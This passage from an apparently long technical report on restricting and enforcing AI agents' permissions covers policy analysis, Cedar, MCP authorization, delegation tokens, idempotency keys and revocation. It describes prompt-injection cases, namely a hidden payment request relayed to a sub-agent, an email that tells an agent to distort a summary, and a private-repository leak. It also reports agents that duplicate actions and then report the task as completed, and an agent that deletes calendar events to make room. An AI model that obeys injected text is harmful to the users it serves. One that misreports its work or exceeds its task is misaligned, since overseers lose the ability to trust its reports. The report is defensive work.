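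Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape of cells according to a fixed table. They showed how to build an access matrix that imitates any such machine:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a principal, and the right "own" links each principal to the next.
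- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the principal has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right, held by the principal whose cell the machine is reading.
- Each entry in the machine's table becomes one or two commands, which replace the symbol and pass the state to a neighbouring principal. If the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new principal.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the access matrix simulates the Turing machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine this for every machine, so none can determine safety for every access control system, which makes the safety problem undecidable.

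It may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Restricting the commands also helps, but Harrison and colleagues found only unattractive restrictions. If commands can't create anything, an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe, but it probably needs exponential time in the worst case. If each command has only one step, an algorithm can also decide this, but a user can no longer create a file and become its owner in one command.

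The 1976 definition concerns whether a right can appear anywhere new. An organisation usually wants to know whether a particular principal can get a particular right over a particular resource. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors in the original paper and proved that this more practical question is also undecidable.

A platform where agents create other agents and pass on rights has the features that cause this difficulty. Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a related result about agents' behaviour in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. If an agent can use a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A grant can make this prediction unnecessary by limiting which calls the agent can make. But if a permitted call runs any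 program the agent writes, checking the call's name doesn't reveal what the program will do.

### Role systems that software can analyse

Large organisations can't leave every change to one administrator. Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, give the example of a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. They studied two kinds of role system in which many people can change who holds a role, and found that software can answer most safety questions about these systems quickly.

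In both kinds, a rule lets members of one role add people to other roles if those people already hold certain roles. The first kind doesn't let people remove members, and the analysis can leave out changes by trusted users. The second kind allows removal and has no list of trusted users.

In one example, Alice is a part-time engineer. Bob, a manager, may make any full-time engineer a project lead. Carol, who works in human resources, may make anyone full-time. If the organisation trusts Carol not to misuse this power, the analysis leaves out her changes and shows that Alice can never become a project lead. Without that assumption, the analysis shows that the organisation's security depends on Carol, because she could make Alice full-time and Bob could then make Alice a project lead.

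Software can answer these questions in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size:

- Could this user ever get this permission?
- Will this user always keep it?
- Could anyone outside a fixed list ever get it?
- Could anyone ever hold both of these roles?

Comparing two groups that can both change is harder. For example, the organisation may want to know whether everyone with access to the office will always be an employee. An algorithm can answer this, but no known method is fast in every case.

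The fast methods also assume that only role membership can change freely, while trusted administrators control what each role permits. Rules can require someone to hold a role, but can't require them not to hold one. Software can check whether anyone could end up with two conflicting roles, but these methods don't cover systems that block people from holding both. Li and Tripunitara left open how to analyse such systems.

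This advantage of restricted models carries over to task grants when a role limits what the grants can allow. If the analysis shows that the support agent can never join a role that allows price changes, no task grant can let it change prices, not even a badly written one. The organisation has to analyse only the roles, even if it issues hundreds of different grants a day.

The advantage comes from restricting how access can change, which doesn't require roles. Tripunitara and Li point to Graham and Denning's older scheme, which uses the same kind of access matrix as Harrison and colleagues but allows only specific ways of transferring rights. Software can check its safety in polynomial time. Progent's restriction is even simpler, since an agent can't gain a right outside its policy until somebody approves an expansion.

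### Cedar

Cedar, the Amazon policy language that can control agents' tools, leaves out features that would make policies hard to compare. Its policies can't contain general loops or change data, and the order of the rules doesn't matter (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Every check therefore finishes and gives the same answer for the same request, policies and data.

A compiler translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The translation is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver never misses a difference between two policies, never reports a false one, and in principle always reaches an answer. In tests on example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cutler and colleagues also proved important properties of the language in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs.

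In one example, a to-do list application has a rule that allows every user to create lists and see the lists they own, and another that forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer combines them into a single rule that allows both actions to everyone except interns. The solver finds a request that the old policy allowed and the new one refuses, in which an intern asks to see their own lists. The developer can fix the rule by applying the exception only to creating lists.

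According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), when Cedar checks a request, it ignores any rule that causes an error, such as one that refers to missing information. If the ignored rule is a "forbid" rule, Cedar may allow a request that the rule's author meant to block. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by comparing the rules with a schema, which lists the application's types of data and its actions. Anyone who uses Cedar for an agent should run the validator before each change takes effect.

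*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a way to turn an agent's written instructions into Cedar policies. Its main limitation is that Cedar is stateless, so any rule about earlier calls depends on other software to record them. Cedar's solver can prove properties of the policy, but not that this other software works.

A simpler language may not be enough. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control system for agents in which rules compare a piece of information with a fixed value, such as an amount with $80. On 81 requests based on Cedar's published examples, it gave the same answer as Cedar 78 times. It never allowed a request that Cedar refused, but it refused three of the ten that Cedar allowed. Its rules could express less than a quarter of what the example policies required, because many of those policies compare two pieces of information, such as a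 document's owner and the person asking to read it.

### Whether the grant says what its author meant

A solver can prove that one policy is narrower than another even if both are wrong. If an employee mistakenly wrote the $80 limit in cents, as 8,000, a revised limit of 7,500 would count as narrower.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by asking a reviewer to approve small statements before a model writes the full policy. In its example, a musician shares an album through an app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. A model writes one condition in Cedar for each sentence in the requirements. The reviewer, who can be a person or another model, sees a plain-English version of each condition beside the original sentence.

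AutoCedar combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. A floor contains requests that the final policy must allow, such as a band member downloading a track that isn't under embargo. A ceiling contains every request that the policy may allow for a particular action. The solver then checks, for each action, that

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

If the check fails, the solver produces a counterexample and the model tries again. The floors and ceilings stay fixed, so the model can't pass the check by changing the target.

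The reviewer can still approve a misreading. Suppose the application's data labels each user something like "band member" without naming the band. A member of any band could then download the album. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check would catch this, because the floors, ceilings and policy would all use the same faulty label. A person has to notice it when reviewing the data.

AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as an independently prepared reference policy in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same language model wrote the policy directly. Some of the remaining differences may concern requests that the requirements left open. In a test based on requirements from healthcare, education and conference management, AutoCedar's data model could express 270 of 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of them correctly. When the language model wrote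 the policies directly, it could express 253 of the requests and decided 109 correctly.

### Testing a grant

Testing a grant on specific cases can reveal mistakes that look reasonable in a rule. Someone other than whoever wrote the grant should write down the expected results, preferably without looking at the grant. Otherwise, the same misunderstanding, such as confusing dollars with cents, may appear in both the grant and its tests.

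A grant needs tests that must pass as well as tests that must fail. Ajar, the benchmark by Sharma and colleagues that measures excess permissions, generates seven kinds of test, and all of them suit the $80 refund grant:

| Kind of test | Request | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needed call | Refund $75 on order 4417 | allow |
| Wrong resource | Refund $75 on order 4471 | refuse |
| Missing argument | Refund $75 without an order number | refuse |
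| Value outside the limit | Refund $80.01 on order 4417 | refuse |
| Wrong type | Refund the text "75" instead of the number | refuse |
| Unneeded tool | Change the customer's address | refuse |
| Attacker's goal | Send $75 to an account named in a hostile email | refuse |

Ajar creates its tests from AgentDojo's tasks and their model solutions. It replays a solution up to a certain point, then records whether the defence allows a possible next call. It never runs the agent, so a defence gets no credit when an agent ignores an attack. It also tests needed calls in other workable sequences, because an agent may, for example, list the standing orders before or after it reads the landlord's letter.

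Sharma and colleagues define a defence's leakage as the share of unneeded calls it allows, weighted by harm, and its sufficiency as the share of needed calls it allows.

Under Ajar's harm scale, each of the five bad payments in the refund table would have a weight of 27 and the reversible address change a weight of 3, for a total of 138. A grant that failed only on the $80.01 refund would have a leakage of 27/138, or about 20%. One that failed only on the address change would have a leakage of about 2%.

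### How much current defences leave open

Sharma and colleagues ran 10,471 tests on five defences. The table shows the results when Claude Sonnet 5 made each defence's decisions or wrote its policies. The last column compares how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with and without the defence.

| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of needed tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | not tested |
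| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant, which predicts what the user would allow | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| List of exact calls, written from the answers | 0.2% | 91% | not tested |

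Leakage was almost the same with AC4A and Progent, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with AC4A. Attack success rates wouldn't have distinguished the defences either, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on the researchers' agent even without a defence.

Permissions can also be too broad even when the attack success rate is low. In the rent task, the agent had to raise a standing order to 1,200. Progent allowed that change, but it would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to zero. No attack in the benchmark involved doing this, so the attack success rate wouldn't have reflected the problem.

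Ajar also shows the value of Progent's updates. Freezing the initial policy raised leakage from 10.3% to 16.1% and hardly changed sufficiency. These figures count each possible call once, at the earliest point where Ajar offers it. When calls were counted at every point in the task, Progent's leakage was only 3.4%, because its policy tightens as the agent works. But Progent also refused 23% of the calls that the agent was entitled to make but didn't strictly need at that point. It allowed 16 such calls at one point in a task and refused them at another equally valid point.

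The differences between defences with similar scores are too small to rank them reliably. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% over three identical runs, because the model wrote a different policy each time. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules about what a task needs. The tests also change one argument at a time and use only values from the benchmark's data, so they can miss a grant that fails on an unusual combination.

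An organisation can build a similar set of tests from its own completed tasks and add a test whenever a grant causes a problem. If a person writes the grant and ordinary software enforces it, running the tests once is enough until the grant or a tool changes. If a model writes a new grant for each task, the organisation should repeat the tests several times and look at the worst result as well as the average.

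## Enforcing a grant across tools, sub-agents and time

A grant can pass all of its tests and still fail to limit the agent, because several pieces of software handle each request before it takes effect, and any of them may drop a limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The software correctly records a policy that names the summary and the recipient, but then issues a credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends a different document to Bob, the mail service delivers it, because the credential is valid for sending mail and doesn't restrict the document or the recipient.

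### What enforcement has to guarantee

Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those credentials and rules would let happen, α translates those effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy allows. The condition requires that the user has approved anything the controls would let through. Because it covers what could happen, the general mail permission violates it even if the agent only ever writes to Alice. Controls that block some approved messages still satisfy the condition, though they also prevent some useful work.

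The translation α is easy to get wrong. The policy names Alice, but the mail service receives an address. If that address belongs to a mailing list that includes Bob, software that translates it as "Alice" will find no violation. The translation should therefore overestimate the effects, for example by treating an unknown address as one that could reach anybody. According to Zhou and Zhang, software can check the condition automatically if the translation does this, if the policy and the tools' effects use a simple enough logical language, and if the agent cannot bypass the controls. To enforce a limit on a total, the software must check whole sequences of effects.

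Someone also has to know what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. If a contract leaves out an effect, the check misses it. A tool may also start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or arguments, so someone has to compare its behaviour across versions. Effect contracts are a research proposal, and they will be hardest to apply to hosted services, whose code the customer can't inspect.

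### Where to check a request

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point. An enforcement point closer to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. The table applies their comparison to the message for Alice, covering the places that matter most here.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What slips past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, the recipient, the text and often the task | Calls by another route, and anything the tool does internally |
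| Web request | The address, the method and the data sent | Effects outside the web traffic it intercepts |
| Operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Misuse of a connection it allows |
| The mail service | The actual recipient and message | The user's task, unless the credential carries it |

A check on the tool call can compare an email's recipient with the grant, but it can't stop an agent with command-line access from contacting the mail service directly. It also can't detect a tool that secretly copies every message to the tool's developer.

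A system called ceLLMate intercepts the web requests that a browser agent makes. To enforce a rule about purchases, it must identify the requests that make up a purchase, and a website can change those at any time. AgentBound confines MCP servers, the programs that provide an agent's tools. It can block a tool's access to files or the network, but once it lets a program connect to the mail service, it can't distinguish a message to Alice from one to Bob. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that erases the disk but can't determine whether the task justifies an email.

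Enforcement points can also fail when a name comes to refer to a different file between the check and the action. Suppose the agent has permission to read `report.txt`, and after the check another program replaces that file with a link to the payroll. The agent would then read the payroll. ZTAC, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, works out which object a name refers to before deciding whether to allow the operation, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

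Surapani and colleagues recommend using several layers. Layers help only if at least one of them can check requests against the limit and can't be bypassed. For the message to Alice, the simplest way to do this is to keep the mail credential away from the agent. An intermediary holds the credential, compares each request with the full grant, and sends the message itself. The agent can't bypass the intermediary because it has no credential that the mail service would accept. MiniScope keeps reusable credentials from the agent in this way. In a protocol called SUDP, the credentials' custodian carries out only the operation that the user approved.

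A gateway is a good place for such an intermediary, but it has to read enough of the request. Since July, every MCP request over the web has had to carry the tool's name in a header, which lets gateways "authorize on headers directly", according to Model Context Protocol (2026). This is fast, but a gateway that reads only the name `send_mail` can't check the recipient. The new version also lets servers choose arguments to be copied into headers, so a developer who wants the gateway to restrict recipients should include the recipient among them.

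### Credentials that carry their own limits

The mail service could enforce the limit itself if the credential included it. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a text into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. Suppose the mail service has a secret key k:

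```
code0 = HMAC(k,     "token 81: send mail")
code1 = HMAC(code0, "recipient is Alice")
code2 = HMAC(code1, "before 18:00 on Friday")
```

To add a restriction, the holder uses the current code as the key for computing the next code, then passes on the text with only the newest code. The service has k, so it can recompute the chain. It accepts a request only if the final code matches and every restriction is met.

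A sub-agent that received code2 can't remove "recipient is Alice", because it would need code0 to build a valid chain without that line. It can add "recipient is Bob", but both restrictions would then apply, and no single recipient satisfies both. This property is called attenuation, and it means each holder can pass on no more access than it has. CAPMAS, a system for groups of agents, has a model choose the initial scope and uses macaroons to stop later agents from widening it. If the model makes the initial scope too wide, the cryptography doesn't correct it.

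Trusted software should attenuate the token by adding restrictions before the agent receives it. If the agent holds the original token, a hidden instruction can make it pass that token on with no restrictions. The service must be able to interpret each restriction, and should refuse a token that contains one it doesn't recognise.

Token exchange, defined in the OAuth standard RFC 8693, can record who is acting for whom. A program presents the user's token, usually with one that identifies the program, and the authorization server issues a new token. As Zhu and Wang note, the new token can represent either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only the user, so the mail service's log doesn't show whether the user or the agent acted. A delegation token names the user as its subject and the agent as its "actor". If the agent hands the work to a sub-agent, a second exchange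 can name the sub-agent as the current actor and keep the first agent's name in the token.

Under the standard, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding on access, so the record of those actors is useful mainly for investigations. A program can request a narrower scope during the exchange, but the standard doesn't guarantee one. An organisation that wants each exchange to reduce access has to configure its authorization server to enforce this.

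### How MCP agents ask for more access

The current MCP rules, from July 2026, aim for agents to start with little access and request more when they need it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out roughly this sequence:

1. The agent's client software contacts a server without a token. The server refuses, and should name the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client requests a token with those scopes, and the user approves it.
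3. Later the agent tries to change a file. The server refuses again and names `files:write`.
4. The client requests a new token with both scopes and retries the call.

Step 2 has a weak fallback. If the server doesn't name any scopes, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. It defends the fallback by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. But the consent screen offers little protection, because people readily approve agents' requests.

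The same guidance allows a server that refuses a call to list related scopes, or scopes the client is expected to need soon, along with the one the call requires. This reduces interruptions, but it turns a request for one permission into a request for several.

Step 4 causes access to accumulate. The client should combine the new scopes with its earlier ones to avoid losing access it still needs, and nothing in the sequence removes a scope when the agent finishes the work that needed it. One passage refers to scopes the client was previously granted, and another to scopes it previously requested. A client that follows the second could ask again for a scope the user has already refused. An organisation can prevent the build-up by starting each task with a new token.

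WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes a case in which a user grants `admin:write` when connecting a server. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database, and the call goes through because the token is valid and its scope is sufficient. WorkOS argues that MCP gives the server no standard way to require proof that the person is still there. MCP's July version does let a tool pause and ask for confirmation, but the answer comes back through the agent's client, so the server has to trust that a person gave it.

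The rules are stricter about where a client can use a token. The client must name the server it wants to use, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives, so a calendar server can't use the agent's token to send mail. This protection works only if the authorization server supports it, and authorization is optional in MCP. The rules don't cover servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output. Those servers take their credentials from the environment.

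MCP also no longer has sessions. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart, gives the agent a handle to include in later calls. Anyone who obtains the handle could try to use the cart, so the guidance is for servers to link each handle to the authenticated user. This keeps other users out but doesn't separate two agents working for the same user. A service that needs this separation should also link the handle to the agent and the task.

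### Delegating to sub-agents

Surapani and colleagues show how a restriction can be lost when one agent passes work to another. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains hidden text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays.

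An attenuated token would have prevented this only if the finance sub-agent had no other access. If the sub-agent also has a service account that can make payments, it doesn't need the first agent's token. As with a role and a task grant, a sub-agent's access for a task should therefore be the intersection of what it may do in general and what the calling agent was allowed to pass on.

Software has to apply this rule, because a sub-agent may not question what it receives. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that models comply with anything that doesn't clearly violate their safety rules. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass through a chain of three agents without any of them objecting. Tomašev and his colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. That would help with misunderstandings, but it can't replace a limit the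 agent is unable to exceed.

Narrowing each credential doesn't preserve a limit on the total. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item. The user's agent delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user receives two items. Macaroons have the same weakness, because two copies of a token restricted to "one purchase" are both valid.

One solution is to divide the limit before delegating, for example by allowing the first purchasing agent one purchase and the second none. With an $80 budget, one could get $50 and the other $30. Together they then can't exceed the total, even without a shared record, as long as trusted software makes the division. But an agent that needs $60 has to stop even if the other spends nothing.

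The alternative is a record that all the agents share. Before buying anything, an agent has to reserve part of the limit:

```
in one indivisible step:
    if used + reserved + requested > limit: refuse
    otherwise: add the request to reserved,
               and record the operation and grant version
```

The first agent's reservation leaves nothing for the second. When the shop confirms the purchase, the software moves the amount from "reserved" to "used". If the shop confirms that the purchase failed and can no longer go through, the software releases the reservation.

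### Retrying after a timeout

A single agent can also buy two items by retrying after a timeout, as the agent that Xu and colleagues describe transferred $500 twice. Checking the shop's records before retrying prevents the second purchase if the first order already appears there.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, in 25,930 runs that included other agent software and safeguards. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they first checked whether it had already happened. When the original request was delayed, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they checked before it took effect, found nothing and tried again. When the network delivered a request twice, no error alerted the agent, and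 the duplication rate was 74%.

Li also proves that no amount of checking can solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within ten minutes when its original request has failed completely, which means it must resend the request within that time. If the original is only delayed and takes effect after 20 minutes, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen in the first ten minutes after a failure, so it resends the request and both take effect. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, a rule that waited for an hour achieved the correct result in 84% of runs, and those runs took about 50 minutes on average.

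Being able to check whether an action took effect can make agents more likely to repeat it. In runs where the original action took effect, the strongest models duplicated actions more often on services that let them look up the result (28% to 31%) than on services that didn't (13%). When they couldn't check, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew what had happened, though a real operator might not.

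A better remedy is to send the same key, called an idempotency key, with every attempt, as Xu and colleagues' system does. The IETF's draft standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) describes how web services should handle these keys. When Li added a key option to every action that needed one, agents used it in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it.

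Models can also pick the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave three OpenAI models a valid key for a timed-out request and showed them a second, invalid one. Two of the models always reused the valid key. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". The test shows that a misleading label can mislead a model about which key to use, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

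Software should therefore create and attach the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key computed from the agent's identity, the type of action, the exact data and the time, rounded to an interval. If a different agent retries, the agent rewords a delivery note, or the retry falls into the next interval, the key changes and the service treats the retry as a new order. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system computes the key only from fields that the tool's developer selects, and recognises repeats for 24 hours by default. Rewording a note makes no difference if the developer left that field out. But if the key depends only on the customer and the product, a customer who wants a second item within that period won't get one. A key that the system assigns when the user approves the purchase avoids both problems.

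MCP doesn't provide such a key automatically. Since July, if a connection breaks while a server is answering, the client has to resend the request with a new ID, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The request ID therefore can't identify a repeated operation, so the tool needs a separate field for the key. A tool's description can include a label marking it as safe to repeat, but Munjal pointed out at a 2026 MCP developer conference in India that nothing in the protocol checks whether the label is true.

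### When the agent changes its plan

Idempotency keys come from systems in which a program repeats the same request. An agent may respond to a timeout by doing something different, and Zhou and Zhang identify three ways in which this can defeat the key:

- **It changes the arguments.** The agent orders the item again with a different delivery option, and the software computes a new key.
- **It splits the request.** After an order for two boxes times out, the agent places two orders for one box each.
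- **It switches tools.** The agent buys the item from another shop, which has no record of the first shop's key.

A key tied to the user's approval solves the first problem if the service rejects a known key that arrives with different arguments. It can't solve the third, because the two shops don't share records. The shared reservation solves that problem because the first order still uses up the user's limit of one while its outcome is unknown, so the enforcement point refuses a purchase from any other shop. The reservation also covers the split order, provided the limit counts boxes or money rather than calls.

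This works only if the enforcement point recognises both actions as purchases. An agent could still buy twice, once through a shopping tool and once through a web browser, if the browser's requests don't count against the limit. Xu and colleagues found that an ordinary ledger on the server prevented repeated use of an approval as well as their own system did, as long as it kept the same records, so the protection comes from the shared record whatever type of token the agent carries.

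Holding a reservation may leave the user waiting for an item that nobody has ordered, but releasing it too early could allow a second purchase. The software should check with the shop what happened to the original order and keep the reservation until it gets a definite answer. It shouldn't rely on the agent's report, because in Li's experiment agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

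### Resources the agent acquires during a task

Some actions, such as renting a computer, opening an account or starting another agent, give the agent new access. Zhu and Wang's system quarantines each new resource until software has checked what it can do. They prove that a system that checks only the transaction can't reliably decide whether the agent may use the resource, because two orders with identical records can deliver resources with different powers.

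Some cloud platforms already separate acquiring a resource from giving it access. AWS, for example, requires one permission to start a virtual computer and another to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang extend the idea to other kinds of resource. Their system reserves any money or other allowance before it places an order. It then quarantines the new resource and activates it only if its abilities fit the grant, given everything else the agent has acquired.

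That check can include rules about combinations. A grant might let an agent hold a resource that reads sensitive data or one that publishes to the internet, but never both. After activation, the agent receives only a handle. An intermediary keeps the real credential and checks each use, so the system can withdraw the resource later. That would be much harder if the agent had a copy of the credential.

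In tests, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a smaller test with real software containers, both legitimate cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorization. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases in advance, so the results show only that the software follows its rules. The rules may not cover everything a provider might supply. The design also assumes that every acquisition goes through the intermediary and that providers report accurately what they have created. If a report is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.

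### What expiry and revocation can stop

When a grant expires or a user withdraws it early, the effect depends on how far the operation has progressed.

| Stage when the grant ends | What this can stop | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the data | The read | |
| The agent has a copy of the data | Further reads | The agent's knowledge of what it has read |
| A message is waiting to go out | The message, if software checks the grant again before sending | |
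| The service has the request but hasn't replied | A retry | The original request, unless the service can cancel it |
| The purchase is complete | Further purchases | The purchase, though a refund may compensate for it |
| Bob has received the document | Further messages | The disclosure |

To check permission again before sending a message, the software needs a record of which version of the grant authorised the message. If the user withdraws approval while the message is queued, the software can find that version and cancel the message. Without this record, the queue may still send it, because the agent had permission when it wrote the message.

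A delayed request can also take effect after the deadline. Once an enforcement point near the agent has let a refund request through, it can't stop the refund. Only the payment service can enforce the deadline when the money moves, so the request has to include the deadline.

Revocation takes effect only where something checks for it. A service that verifies a signed token or a macaroon by itself may accept it until it expires, even if the user has withdrawn the grant. The service can check each request against a list of withdrawn grants, but this adds a delay, and requests have to stop if the list is unavailable. Short-lived tokens are a common compromise. If tokens last five minutes and the system stops renewing them when the user withdraws the grant, the agent loses access within five minutes.

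Withdrawing a grant should end any access that depended on it, including access the agent passed to others. MiniScope cancels the session tokens that depend on a withdrawn authorization. A shared sub-agent is harder because it may be working for two agents at once. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang describe, records each delegation as a link and removes only the withdrawn one, so the sub-agent remains available as long as another valid chain of authorization leads to it. The sub-agent may still remember data from the cancelled task, and removing the link doesn't stop it from using that data in its other task.

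## What a correct grant still allows

Even if an employee writes a grant without mistakes and no request can bypass the enforcement point, the agent can still choose the wrong permitted action, send false information, reveal a secret it has worked out, or leak data through a series of permitted steps. A tool may also do something its description doesn't mention.

### The wrong permitted action

In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room in a calendar for a meeting, and the agent deletes other events to make room. A grant that allows reading and creating events, but not deleting them, prevents this. If the user also wants the agent to move other meetings, the grant has to allow changes to existing events, and the agent could then move a meeting with an important client to six in the morning. AC4A would not prevent that move, because it guarantees only that the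 agent stays within its permissions.

A bad decision can even produce the expected result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system that tracks where an agent's data came from. In one test, a user asked the agent to change a bank password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the amounts and dates but never read the descriptions. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted the task as completed and the agent had broken no rule, but on another account the large payment might have been rent.

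If software can calculate the right action, as PAuth does for some payments, the grant can allow only that action. Otherwise, software can check the outcome. Zhou and Zhang describe VeriSafe Agent, which predicts how a step would change an app's state and compares the change with a logical specification. For a calendar, the specification might require client meetings to fall within office hours. Such a check catches only mistakes that somebody thought to rule out, so actions that are hard to undo still need a person's approval.

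An agent has the most room for such mistakes when it has open web access and no limit on what it may submit. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

### False content in a permitted message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The grant allows the agent to read the emails and message the colleague. Costa and colleagues point out that one of the emails could contain an instruction to make the summary empty. The colleague would notice a blank message, but might not notice a summary that left out one customer's complaint.

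The strictest remedy is a policy that allows only trusted data in the message. It would stop this attack, but the agent could no longer summarise any email from outside the company.

A less drastic remedy is to limit the form of the content. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a system in which an isolated copy of the agent reads an untrusted page and returns only certain kinds of answer, such as a ticket number or a severity chosen from a list. Because the copy can't return free text, a hidden instruction can't reach the main agent. But a hostile page could make the copy report a critical fault as "low", which is a permitted value. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that checking an answer's form doesn't show that it is true. Where the facts matter, the recipient needs a link to the original page.

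Attack statistics can hide this failure. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks on Fides with its policies on, and Costa and colleagues reclassified all three after inspecting them. One reason they give for discounting attacks in their experiments is that some only altered text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything confidential. Their final count of zero therefore isn't evidence that an agent's messages are accurate.

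### Secrets inferred from permitted data

A calendar event marked "weekly" can reveal something about a week the agent isn't allowed to read. Sharma and Grossman consider it debatable whether the calendar's permission function is at fault, and they place the problem outside what access control can enforce. The calendar could hide the word "weekly", or require permission for every week in which the event takes place. Neither change helps if the agent is allowed to read four weeks and finds the same appointment in each, because it can infer that the appointment is probably weekly.

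An agent can also reveal a secret through the information it chooses not to delete. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Emily wants to learn the mental health diagnosis of her ex-husband, Mark, which Jane's agent can access. Emily creates a shared page that mixes true and false information about Mark, then asks the agent to clean it up. The agent has permission to edit the page and writes nothing confidential, but it reveals which entries are true by refusing to delete them.

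Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records with their owner. It uses conventional software to intercept every call that writes or shares anything, whether or not the agent treats the request as sensitive. Where necessary, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. This model doesn't see the conversation, so Emily can't use the conversation to influence it.

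In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, the clean-up attack had a leak rate of 34.7% against an earlier defence and 0% against FlowSeal. Across all tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of protected items. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

FlowSeal still relies on a model to judge whether an edit reveals a diagnosis, because that depends on what the edit means. It also protects only labelled records, and Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study.

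### Permitted steps that together leak data

Elastic least privilege bans the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison calls this the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, and *GitInject* (2026) uses the term for agents that work on code repositories. An attacker uses the untrusted content to tell the agent which private data to fetch and where to put it. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak.

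Levi's *GitLost* reports a 2026 demonstration by the security company Noma involving GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an agent handle routine work on public and private code repositories. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, which is a bug report or request. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

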